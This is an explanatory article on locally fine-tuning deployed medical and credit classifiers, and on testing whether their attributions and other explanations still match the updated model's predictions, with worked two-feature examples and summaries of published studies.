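# Fine-tuning a deployed classifier on local data, and whether its explanations still match its predictions

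## Local fine-tuning, explanations, and what a mismatch is

A classifier is a program that assigns a record to one of a few classes. For example, it might classify a patient's blood tests as sepsis or no sepsis, or a loan applicant's finances as accept or refuse. Hospitals and banks often use a classifier that someone else built from other people's records. Local fine-tuning means training a deployed classifier further on records from one site.

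Many classifiers give an explanation with each prediction, such as a ranked list of the inputs that raised a patient's risk or a sentence of reasons. Fine-tuning changes the classifier, and may or may not change whatever produces the explanation. In either case, the explanation could be right or wrong. It may change after an update and correctly describe the changed model, or stay the same and become false.

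### From record to label

Most classifiers first compute a score, a single number that rises with the evidence for one class. The weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how much each input adds to the score. A fixed curve, usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability, and a threshold turns the probability into a label. The default threshold is usually 0.5, which works badly for rare conditions, so developers often choose one to suit the task. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) built a classifier that screened emergency patients for COVID-19 and set its thresholds to catch 85% of infected patients.

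The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another. With two input variables, it can be drawn as a line with patients classified as positive on one side and those classified as negative on the other. Changing the threshold moves the boundary to another contour of the same score. Changing the weights changes the score itself, so the boundary can turn or bend as well as shift.

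### Why sites train further, and what they gain

Patients, equipment, clinical practices and outcome rates differ between sites. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) combined nine intensive-care databases from three continents. They listed differences in the hardware and software for recording vital signs, policies on prescribing and the frequency of laboratory tests, rules for which patients enter the database, and which variables are rarely measured. Jin, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *PANCDetect*, a study of pancreatic cancer prediction, that coding systems and care-seeking behaviour also vary. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the proportion of hospital encounters with sepsis ranged from 2.2%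 to 7.1% across four US health systems.

The model in that study, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, is an example of how common local training has become. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health record software, reported in August 2025 that organisations running 731 hospitals were using it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The vendor fixed the model's architecture, inputs and training settings. The hospital group matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters. Dutta and colleagues call this step local training, and it is the same step that Wong and colleagues call fine-tuning.

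The COVID-19 study gives a clean measurement of the gain. Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network at each of four English NHS trusts. They tested each network at the other three trusts without changes, with a new threshold, and after fine-tuning on half of the receiving trust's training data. They also trained a model for each trust on its own data alone. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient scores higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients the classifier caught. Figures for imported models are averages.

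| Trust | AUROC, as is | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, local model only | Sensitivity, as is | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

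Fine-tuning raised the AUROC at every site, but by no more than 0.02. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from changing the threshold alone, which doesn't affect the AUROC because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients. The fine-tuned model outperformed the model trained only on local data in just one place, Bedfordshire, which had 1,177 patients, while each of the other sites had more than 10,000. Bedfordshire's test set included only 29 infected patients, so that comparison is imprecise.

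A later study found larger effects in both directions. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) took classifiers trained on records from a Boston hospital and trained them further on 5% of the records from the University of Chicago's hospital, about 7,000 hospitalisations. The AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.766 for predicting a move to intensive care and from 0.675 to 0.808 for mechanical ventilation. It fell from 0.914 to 0.892 for death in hospital and from 0.750 to 0.727 for a stay of a week or more.

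Burkhart and colleagues suggest that predictions of intensive care and ventilation had transferred so poorly because hospital policy, free beds and pandemic triage affect who receives these treatments, whereas death is a distinct and well-documented event. If so, fine-tuning partly taught the model how Chicago allocates these treatments, and an accurate explanation of the new predictions should reflect that. The training records came from the first five weeks of the pandemic, in March and April 2020, and the test records from May 2020 onwards, so the test is hard and perhaps atypical.

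How much a site gains depends heavily on how many records it has. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the best choice is to use the outside model unchanged when a site has very few patients, refit it when there are more, and train on local data alone when there are plenty. For a Chinese children's intensive-care unit, fewer than 100 local patients were enough for a local model to match the outside one at predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports that local models generally became competitive only after several thousand examples. In *PULSE-ICU* (2025), a pretrained intensive-care model fine-tuned on 30% of a new dataset beat a model trained from scratch on all of it, except on eICU, by far the largest dataset.

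*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a handful of local ultrasound images made the model's measurements worse. The study had only eighteen patients, and its model outputs a length rather than a class, but fine-tuning a classifier on very few local images probably carries the same risk.

Some of the most striking before-and-after figures are weak evidence of what fine-tuning itself does, because the models also changed in other ways. In the evaluation by Wong and colleagues, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. But version 2 is also a different kind of model, and every site had fine-tuned it, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how it would have performed without fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a model at the University of Michigan, and its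 AUROC for pancreatic cancer within six months rose from 0.711 to 0.927, but they added laboratory results as a new input at the same time.

### What a site can train

A site with full access to the model can update all of its weights, as Yang and colleagues did with their single-hidden-layer network. They took small steps to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training overwrites what the model has already learned. For deeper networks, they suggest freezing some of the weights.

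One way to do that is to train only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score. Another is to insert adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and train only those. Models made of decision trees allow a similar compromise. Londschien and colleagues kept each tree's decision rules and updated only the values at the ends of its branches, because estimating those values takes fewer patients.

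A site without access to the model's weights can still reset the threshold, since that requires only the model's outputs and some local patients with known outcomes. Sites often need to do this anyway. For example, the score at which the Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another.

### Four kinds of explanation

These choices affect explanations differently, depending on where the explanation comes from.

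An attribution is a score for how much one input feature, word or pixel contributed to a prediction. Software computes attributions from the classifier, either by using the gradient (how fast the output changes as an input changes) or by altering the inputs and measuring the effect on the output. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, alter the inputs. Many methods measure contributions against a baseline, a reference input such as the average record. Some guarantee additivity, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Because attributions are computed from the classifier itself, they reflect an update as long as the software uses the new version.

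Computing attributions can be slow, so a developer may train a second model to produce them directly. An explainer is any procedure or separate model that produces explanations. A separately trained explainer has its own weights, which do not change when the classifier is fine-tuned.

Other classifiers have the explanation built in. They first score concepts that people can name, such as fluid around the lungs on an X-ray, and then compute the label from those scores. After fine-tuning, a score can end up measuring something other than the concept it is named after.

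Finally, a language model can output a label together with written reasons. If the local records contain labels but no reasons, training on them corrects the label but doesn't directly correct the reasons.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and mismatch

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the current model's prediction depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A doctor who reads that high lactate drove a sepsis alert will find this plausible because lactate rises in sepsis, but the model may have relied on the patient's ward instead.

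Explanation change is the difference between the old and new model versions' explanations for the same input. Many papers call it explanation drift. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as the change from φ(f_θ, x) to φ(f_θ′, x), where x is the input, φ the explanation method, and θ and θ′ the weights before and after the update. Because the input is fixed, any difference must come from the model or the explainer. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) separates stability, which concerns a changing model, from robustness, which concerns a fixed model and a changing input.

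A mismatch is an explanation that does not describe the current model's prediction. A stale explanation is a mismatch that arises because the explanation or its explainer was made for an earlier version of the model. Explanation change is easy to measure by comparing two explanations, but finding a mismatch requires establishing what the current model depends on.

### A two-feature example, and four cases

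Consider an example classifier with two inputs, a laboratory value x1 and a care-pathway marker x2, which records how the hospital has been handling the patient. Both inputs are standardised, so zero is the average patient's value. Zero is also the baseline.

- Old version: score = 2·x1 + 0·x2
- Fine-tuned version: score = 1·x1 + 1·x2

Fine-tuning has moved half the weight from the laboratory value to the marker. For a model this simple, each input's attribution is its weight times its value.

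Patient A has the values (1.5, 1.5). The old score is 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 and the new score is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0, so the probability is 0.95 both times, but the attributions change from (3.0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5). Patient B has the values (1.5, −2). The old score is also 3.0, but the new score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the label changes from positive to negative. The new attributions are (1.5, −2).

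The old boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0, and the new one is the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0. Patients between the two lines change label. If the inputs were independent and normally distributed, these patients would make up a quarter of the total. Patient A lies outside that region and keeps the same score because x1 equals x2.

Suppose that after the update, the hospital's screen shows either recomputed attributions or the old ones. The two patients then cover all four combinations.

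| Prediction | Explanation shown | In the example | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | A, screen still shows (3.0, 0) | Only if the model still uses the inputs as before. Here it does not, so the explanation is stale. |
| Unchanged | Changed | A, screen shows (1.5, 1.5) | Yes, if the new explanation is faithful, as it is here. |
| Changed | Unchanged | B, screen still shows (3.0, 0) | Not here. It can be after a change of threshold alone. |
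| Changed | Changed | B, screen shows (1.5, −2) | Yes, as far as the explanation goes. The new label may still be wrong. |

The mismatch is easiest to miss when patient A is shown with the old explanation, because nothing on the screen has changed. That explanation, (3.0, 0), implies that the marker makes no difference, but setting the marker to zero lowers the new score to 1.5, a probability of 0.82. For patient B, the old explanation at least looks odd, because it shows strong positive evidence beside a negative label.

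A changed prediction with an unchanged explanation is not always an error. If a site only raises its threshold, a patient can lose the positive label while the score, and every input's contribution to it, stays the same. Bahumanya and colleagues found a more worrying instance in tissue images, though they studied adaptation without local labels, which is related to local fine-tuning but not the same. One method, T3A, adjusts only the templates that the model compares images with when it picks a class. The explanation maps stayed the same, at 1.000 on an index where 1 means no change, but the area under the curve fell by 0.134 on average, a drop that monitoring the maps alone would have missed.

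Even a faithful change can disadvantage someone who acted on the earlier explanation. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan mainly because the applicant's salary is low, so the applicant tries to earn more. The bank then updates its model, and the credit score becomes the main reason for refusal. Both explanations were correct when the bank gave them, but a higher salary is now less likely to get the applicant the loan.

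## How the match between an explanation and a prediction is defined and tested

The loan applicant's two explanations were correct by assumption, but a real classifier's explanations have to be tested. Researchers designed most of the available tests for a single, unchanging model. A site can also use them after fine-tuning, as long as it runs them on the version now in use.

### What counts as faithful

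Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility and call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with expert-marked evidence does not test faithfulness either, because experts mark what the model should have used.

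Explanations that help users make better decisions also may not match the model's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the odd-looking highlights coincide with errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

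Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found one in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This has to apply to whole models, not single records. Both versions of the example classifier give patient A a score of 3.0, but for different reasons, and only their scores for other patients, such as B, show that the versions differ. A tester who expected equal scores to have equal explanations would reject the correct new explanation for patient A.

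A related assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar records, so their explanations should be similar too. This leads to tests of stability, which here means keeping the model fixed and changing the input slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure it as max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation φ when the input x moves by at most a distance r:

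max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Lower values are better, but Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation gets the best possible value if it never changes. A hospital screen that showed the same list of reasons for every patient and every model version would therefore get a perfect score.

Stability can also be measured in more than one way, relative to the model's input or to its output. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers on deliberately perturbed images, which made their explanation maps steadier when noise was added to the input. But the maps became less stable relative to the model's output, so they could change even when the output barely changed. On pictures of clothing, the measure of this instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for gradient maps. On two other datasets it rose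 only slightly.

### Checking the numbers in an attribution

The simplest numerical test uses additivity. If f is the model's score, x the input, x′ the baseline and φᵢ the attribution of input i, then

additivity error = |Σφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′))|

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which accumulates the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Its attributions satisfy additivity, which the paper calls completeness. For a method with this guarantee, an additivity error too large to come from numerical approximation points to a fault, such as attributions left over from an earlier version of the classifier.

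Patient B's old attributions, (3.0, 0), sum to 3.0. The new score is −0.5 and the baseline score is 0, so the error is 3.5. Patient A's old attributions also sum to 3.0, but the new score is 3.0 as well, so the error is zero. Patient A's outdated explanation passes the test because additivity constrains only the total, and fine-tuning changed how that total is divided between the inputs.

To check how an explanation divides the score among the inputs, the tester has to change each input separately. The old explanation for patient A implies that setting x1 to its baseline lowers the score by 3.0. In the new model, this change lowers the score by only 1.5, from 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0 to 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Resetting x2 alone also lowers the score by 1.5, but the old explanation implies no change. The recomputed attributions, (1.5, 1.5), match the model in both cases.

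Yeh and colleagues generalise this comparison in a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The tester draws a change I at random, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual fall in the score with the fall that the explanation implies. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two falls over many draws. In this formula, φ holds weights per unit of input, not contributions, so patient A's old explanation becomes (2, 0) and the new one becomes (1, 1).

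The result depends on which changes the tester draws. If each draw resets one of patient A's inputs, the old explanation is wrong by 1.5 every time, so its infidelity is 2.25. If each draw resets both inputs, the test is the same as the additivity test. The implied and actual falls are both 3.0, so infidelity is zero.

Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each have the lowest possible infidelity under some choice of changes. The plain gradient is best for tiny changes to single inputs, and Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are best for a particular way of resetting groups of inputs. The choice of changes can therefore determine which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the underlying tension between accuracy at the record itself and accuracy averaged over the neighbourhood that the changes define.

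### Deleting what the explanation ranks highest

Some explanations only mark the important words or pixels, without claiming how much each one adds. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two tests for these. Let m be the probability the model gives to its predicted class, and r the set of marked words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

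sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model relied on the marked words, deleting them should lower the probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If those words are enough for the prediction, keeping only them should lower it very little, so low sufficiency is good. For explanations that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They compare these averages with those for words in random order. Free-text reasons, which need not repeat any words from the input, require other tests.

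On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random order. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, often scored much lower than LIME. On articles about clinical trials, attention weights agreed far better than LIME with the passages that annotators had marked (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random order at −0.001. The more plausible explanation therefore had no measurable link to the prediction. The classifier for these articles was poor, with an F1 score of 0.429 (F1 measures accuracy and has a maximum of 1). But on a fact-checking dataset where the F1 score was 0.870, attention still barely beat random order, at 0.037 against 0.034, while LIME reached 0.212.

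*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves for images. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good explanation produces a sharp drop and a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good explanation produces a large area.

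None of these ranking tests distinguishes the stale explanation from the correct one for patient A. The stale explanation ranks x1 first, and the correct one ranks the inputs equally. Whichever input is set to baseline first, the new model's probability falls from 0.953 to 0.818, and then to 0.5 when both are at baseline.

| Test on patient A, new model | Stale explanation (3.0, 0) | Recomputed explanation (1.5, 1.5) |
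|---|---|---|
| Additivity error | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the implied fall when x1 is reset | 1.5 | 0 |
| Infidelity, one input reset at a time | 2.25 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, top input | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Sufficiency, top input | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Area under deletion curve | 0.772 | 0.772 |

Patient A is a special case because x1 equals x2. For a patient with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the old explanation ranks x1 first and the new one ranks x2 first. Comprehensiveness is 0.07 for the old ranking and 0.22 for the new one. But a test that uses only the ranking will miss any update that changes the size of the contributions but not their order.

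### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether an explanation depends on the model at all. They computed explanation maps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. After each step they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also randomised each layer on its own. If the maps hardly change even when all the weights are random, they cannot be describing what the network learned.

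For a linear model f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so any change in the weights appears in the explanation. Gradient maps also passed the check in deep networks, as did GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

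With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the rank correlation between the signed attributions before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately. Someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training set. If an explanation method gives similar maps for this network and one trained on the true labels, its maps show nothing about how the images relate to their labels. The maps from gradients and GradCAM again changed substantially.

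If a method fails these checks, a site using it could load the new version correctly, recompute every map and still see no sign of the update. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights far less than randomising them does, and a method can respond to the weights and still describe them badly.

The result of the check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. The method still failed on other images, so a site should run the check on its own classifier and records rather than rely on a published list of methods that passed.

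### Agreement between a label and its evidence

A classifier can also output its evidence alongside the label. *Image Classification with Consistent Supporting Evidence* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that grades pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) on chest X-rays. The model also predicts whether each of seven findings that radiologists use is present. One of these is septal lines, short lines at the edge of the lung that support a moderate grade.

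Wang and colleagues used the known radiological links between findings and grades to define two kinds of inconsistency. Evidence is incompatible if a finding supports a more severe grade than the predicted one. It is insufficient if no finding directly supports the predicted grade, as when the model grades an image as severe but finds only septal lines. Their measure R1 is the average number of incompatible findings per image, and R2 is the share of images with insufficient evidence.

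Wang and colleagues used 238,086 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. Grades for 7,802 of them came from keyword searches of the radiologists' reports, and a radiologist corrected the labels of the 498 test images. To make the outputs agree, they added two penalties to the training objective, one for each kind of inconsistency. The table shows averages over three training runs. Accuracy is the share of images assigned the right grade or finding.

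| Penalty weights (incompatible, insufficient) | R1 | R2 | Grade accuracy | Grade AUC | Accuracy for hilar congestion, one of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.507 | 0.048 | 0.524 | 0.852 | 0.771 |
| 3, 3 | 0.277 | 0.023 | 0.523 | 0.865 | 0.801 |
| 10, 6 | 0.218 | 0.030 | 0.512 | 0.862 | 0.759 |
| 30, 10 | 0.112 | 0.019 | 0.499 | 0.846 | 0.679 |

Without penalties, the model produced about one incompatible finding for every two images, even though Wang and colleagues had made the training labels perfectly consistent. The strongest penalties removed most of these conflicts but slightly reduced accuracy in grading, and reduced it more for some findings. The runs varied a lot, though. With weights of 10 and 6, the standard deviation of R1 was 0.205, nearly as large as the average. Each penalty used alone worsened the problem it didn't target, because a model that reports fewer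 findings produces fewer conflicts but also less support.

R1 and R2 measure whether the findings and the grade agree, not whether the findings are a faithful explanation. The network does not compute the grade from the findings, so consistent findings don't show that the grade depended on them. The penalties also take the predicted grade as given and push the findings towards it. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the findings were consistent with the predicted grade even when that grade was wrong. They argue that this is useful, because a clinician can look at the X-ray, see that the finding is absent and understand why the grade is wrong. That seems right, but it makes the findings a good way to check the grade rather than an explanation of how the model reached it. A conflict between the findings and the grade is still worth catching, since at least one of them must be wrong or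 the case must be an exception to the radiological rule.

### Objections to deletion tests

Resetting or deleting an input often produces a record unlike any the model has seen. If a hospital starts the care pathway only after a high laboratory result, almost no real patient has both patient A's marker value and an average laboratory value. The model's score for that invented patient may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed the same problem in images, where an oval patch of pixels on a plain background can look like a balloon, so they used blurring in the insertion test.

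The best-known way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar records is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The tester deletes the top-ranked inputs from every record, trains a new model on the altered records so that they are familiar to it, and measures how much accuracy drops. By this test, many popular explanation methods did no better than deleting inputs at random.

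In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace much of this poor performance to the test itself. ROAR deletes the inputs with the highest attributions, so those with strongly negative attributions remain. A negative attribution marks an input as evidence for another class, but the input often carries information about the correct class too, and the retrained model learns to use it. In an image of a kite, for instance, parts of the kite had negative attributions and remained visible after ROAR had removed 90% of the image.

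Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked inputs, deleting the rest and fine-tuning the existing model on what remains. Their fastest variant trains only the last layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the usual number of epochs (passes through the training data), which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the model under test. But any retraining replaces at least part of the model being explained. If x1 and x2 rise and fall together, a retrained model can use x2 to recover most of the information lost by deleting x1, so x1 will look unimportant even if the deployed model relies on it heavily. The original deletion test, with realistic replacement values, is probably still the better starting point for a site that needs to know which inputs its current model uses.

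*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the choice of baseline strongly affects how attribution methods rank on deletion and insertion tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion, which starts from the real image, favours sharp maps, while insertion, which starts from an arbitrary baseline, favours maps that spread importance more widely.

Patient A shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose the hospital changes the marker's baseline from 0 to 1.5 because most of its own patients have that value. Resetting x2 to the baseline now does nothing, so the stale explanation's zero for the marker is correct. But the new model's score at the baseline is 1.5, so its output exceeds the baseline output by only 1.5. The stale attributions still sum to 3.0, so they now fail the additivity test that they passed before.

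One remedy is to test with several replacement values. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which scores explanations by their insertion area minus their deletion area, uses two kinds of perturbation because of this sensitivity. Cai and colleagues warn that testing with a different baseline from the one used to compute the attributions can introduce bias. Testers can follow both pieces of advice by recomputing the attributions for each baseline.

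Both problems arise from the lack of a ground truth, since nobody has a list of correct attributions for a deep network. Cai and colleagues call this a paradox, because judging an explanation requires the knowledge of the model that the explanation was supposed to supply. Researchers can get around this by building tasks where they know the answer, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did with its multi-object images. Success on such tasks is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success on a hospital's records, where several correlated inputs may carry the same information. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than searching for perfectly faithful explanations.

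Finally, the tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm if either lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and a patient has both. An explanation that names only lactate passes the sufficiency test, because high lactate alone triggers the alarm. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because low blood pressure still triggers the alarm when lactate is removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

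Some researchers take such disagreements to mean that the tests are too unreliable for practical use. Shanklin and colleagues think the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation is meant to convey. A list of attributions can be a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the inputs or just a way to pick out the top few. If a hospital's screen shows numerical contributions, the test has to cover the numbers themselves, and patient A's stale explanation fails it. If the screen shows only the most important input, the stale explanation names an input that matters to the new model, but no more than the other input does.

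Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of inputs, then reports the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on one faithfulness test, so the notice passes that test by construction.

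The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but it does not say how to choose the reasons. One of its examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another uses all applicants. A lender could therefore give the same applicant different principal reasons from the same model, depending on which comparison it chose.

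## How fine-tuning changes the attributions computed from a model

Recomputing attributions from the current version of the model avoids outdated explanations. But the new attributions may differ greatly from the old ones, even for patients whose predictions hardly changed. This can happen because fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the local labels, and many different sets of weights can fit the same labels.

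### Why labels do not fix the attributions

In the two-feature example, suppose the care pathway at the local hospital follows the laboratory value so closely that x1 equals x2 in every local record. For a patient whose two values are both t, the score is

w1·t + w2·t = (w1 + w2)·t

The two features have equal values in every local patient, so a patient's score depends only on the sum of the two weights. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1) all sum to 2, so all three pairs give a patient the same score. But their attributions differ. For patient A, whose values are (1.5, 1.5), the attributions are (3.0, 0) with weights (2, 0), (1.5, 1.5) with weights (1, 1), and (4.5, −1.5) with weights (3, −1).

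The training procedure determines which weights the hospital ends up with. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes each weight in proportion to its input. When the inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount, so training that starts from (2, 0) keeps w1 exactly 2 above w2. If the old weights already fit the local labels, training does not change them.

Many training procedures add an L2 penalty, a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights, to the error that training minimises. This penalty is also called weight decay because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The sum of squares is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), the lowest value for any pair that sums to 2. The penalty closes the gap between the weights while fitting the labels keeps their sum close to 2, so the weights move from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The labels did not require this change, and a penalty on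 the distance from the old weights would have kept (2, 0).

If the hospital tests both versions on more of its own records, their accuracy will be the same, because they make the same prediction for every one of those records. For patient B, whose values are (1.5, −2), the old weights give a probability of 0.95 and the new ones give 0.38. No local patient resembles B, so the local labels provide no evidence about which probability is right. More records with x1 equal to x2 would not help, but a single patient like B might. If that patient did not have the condition, that outcome would be 13 times as probable under the new weights as under the old ones.

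Real inputs rarely match exactly. If x1 and x2 are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the two versions give different labels to about 5% of patients, compared with 25% when the inputs are independent. Most of these patients lie close to both decision boundaries, where the outcome is uncertain. A site with 400 records would have about 20 such patients, probably too few to show which version is more accurate.

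Meyer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations differed between neural networks that started from different random weights.

### What a changed prediction implies

*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2022) works out what additivity implies for a classifier that keeps learning from new records. If an update changes the output for a record, then at least one attribution or the baseline output, φ₀, must change too. For patient B, the score falls by 3.5 while the baseline score stays at 0, so at least one attribution must change.

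Sometimes fine-tuning changes only the baseline score, φ₀. Suppose sepsis is more common at the local hospital and fine-tuning adds a constant, so that the new score is 2·x1 + 0.5. Patient A's score rises from 3.0 to 3.5 and the baseline from 0 to 0.5, so the attributions stay at (3.0, 0). Predictions for patients with x1 between −0.25 and 0 change from negative to positive. The unchanged attributions are correct, because the laboratory value contributes the same amount as before.

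The converse fails. In the original example, patient A's attributions changed although neither the output nor φ₀ did.

Haug and colleagues used additivity to avoid recomputing SHAP values after every update. Their program, CDLEEDS, groups similar records and tests whether the average of f(x) − φ₀ within a group has changed. It recomputes a record's attributions only when this test detects a change or the record moves to another group. They tried it on 100 records from each of four data streams, with a logistic regression classifier. The program skipped 56% to 96% of the recomputations, and its attributions differed from the true SHAP values by 0.10 to 0.45 on average.

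Haug and colleagues consider these errors negligible because some attributions reached 17.5 or −24. This comparison is generous because it sets an average error against the most extreme values. In three of the four streams, they created the changes artificially by shuffling the values of the most informative inputs. Shuffling disrupts the predictions, which is the kind of change CDLEEDS is best able to detect. But a shift of weight between two correlated inputs can leave f(x) − φ₀ the same, as it does for patient A, and CDLEEDS would then keep the outdated attributions.

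Subtracting the old attributions from the new ones shows such a shift directly. For patient A the difference is (−1.5, +1.5), whereas the new attributions alone show only that both inputs now matter equally. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a language model before and after fine-tuning. In one example, the word "headache" had the highest attribution in the fine-tuned model, but "mild" had the largest increase. "Mild" also had the largest increase in all three fine-tuning runs, which used different random seeds.

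### A limit on how far attributions can move

Meyer and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much explanations can change when the gradient itself is the attribution. They first bounded how far the weights can move, then how much that movement can change the gradients.

The derivation starts from a distance between the old dataset D1 and the new dataset D2. Each old record x is paired with a new record x′, and the distance is the total for the best possible pairing:

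d(D1, D2) = min Σ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖

Suppose each dataset has two patients and one laboratory value, with old values of 0 and 2 and new values of 0.5 and 2.5. Pairing 0 with 0.5 and 2 with 2.5 gives a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 4.0, so the distance is 1.0. (The proof uses the average over pairs, which would be 0.5.)

This definition fits local fine-tuning poorly. It requires both datasets to have the same number of records, but a local dataset is usually much smaller than the original. It also compares only the inputs, so two hospitals with identical patients but different outcomes would be at distance zero, even though fine-tuning could change the model. For the result to hold, the distance has to include the labels.

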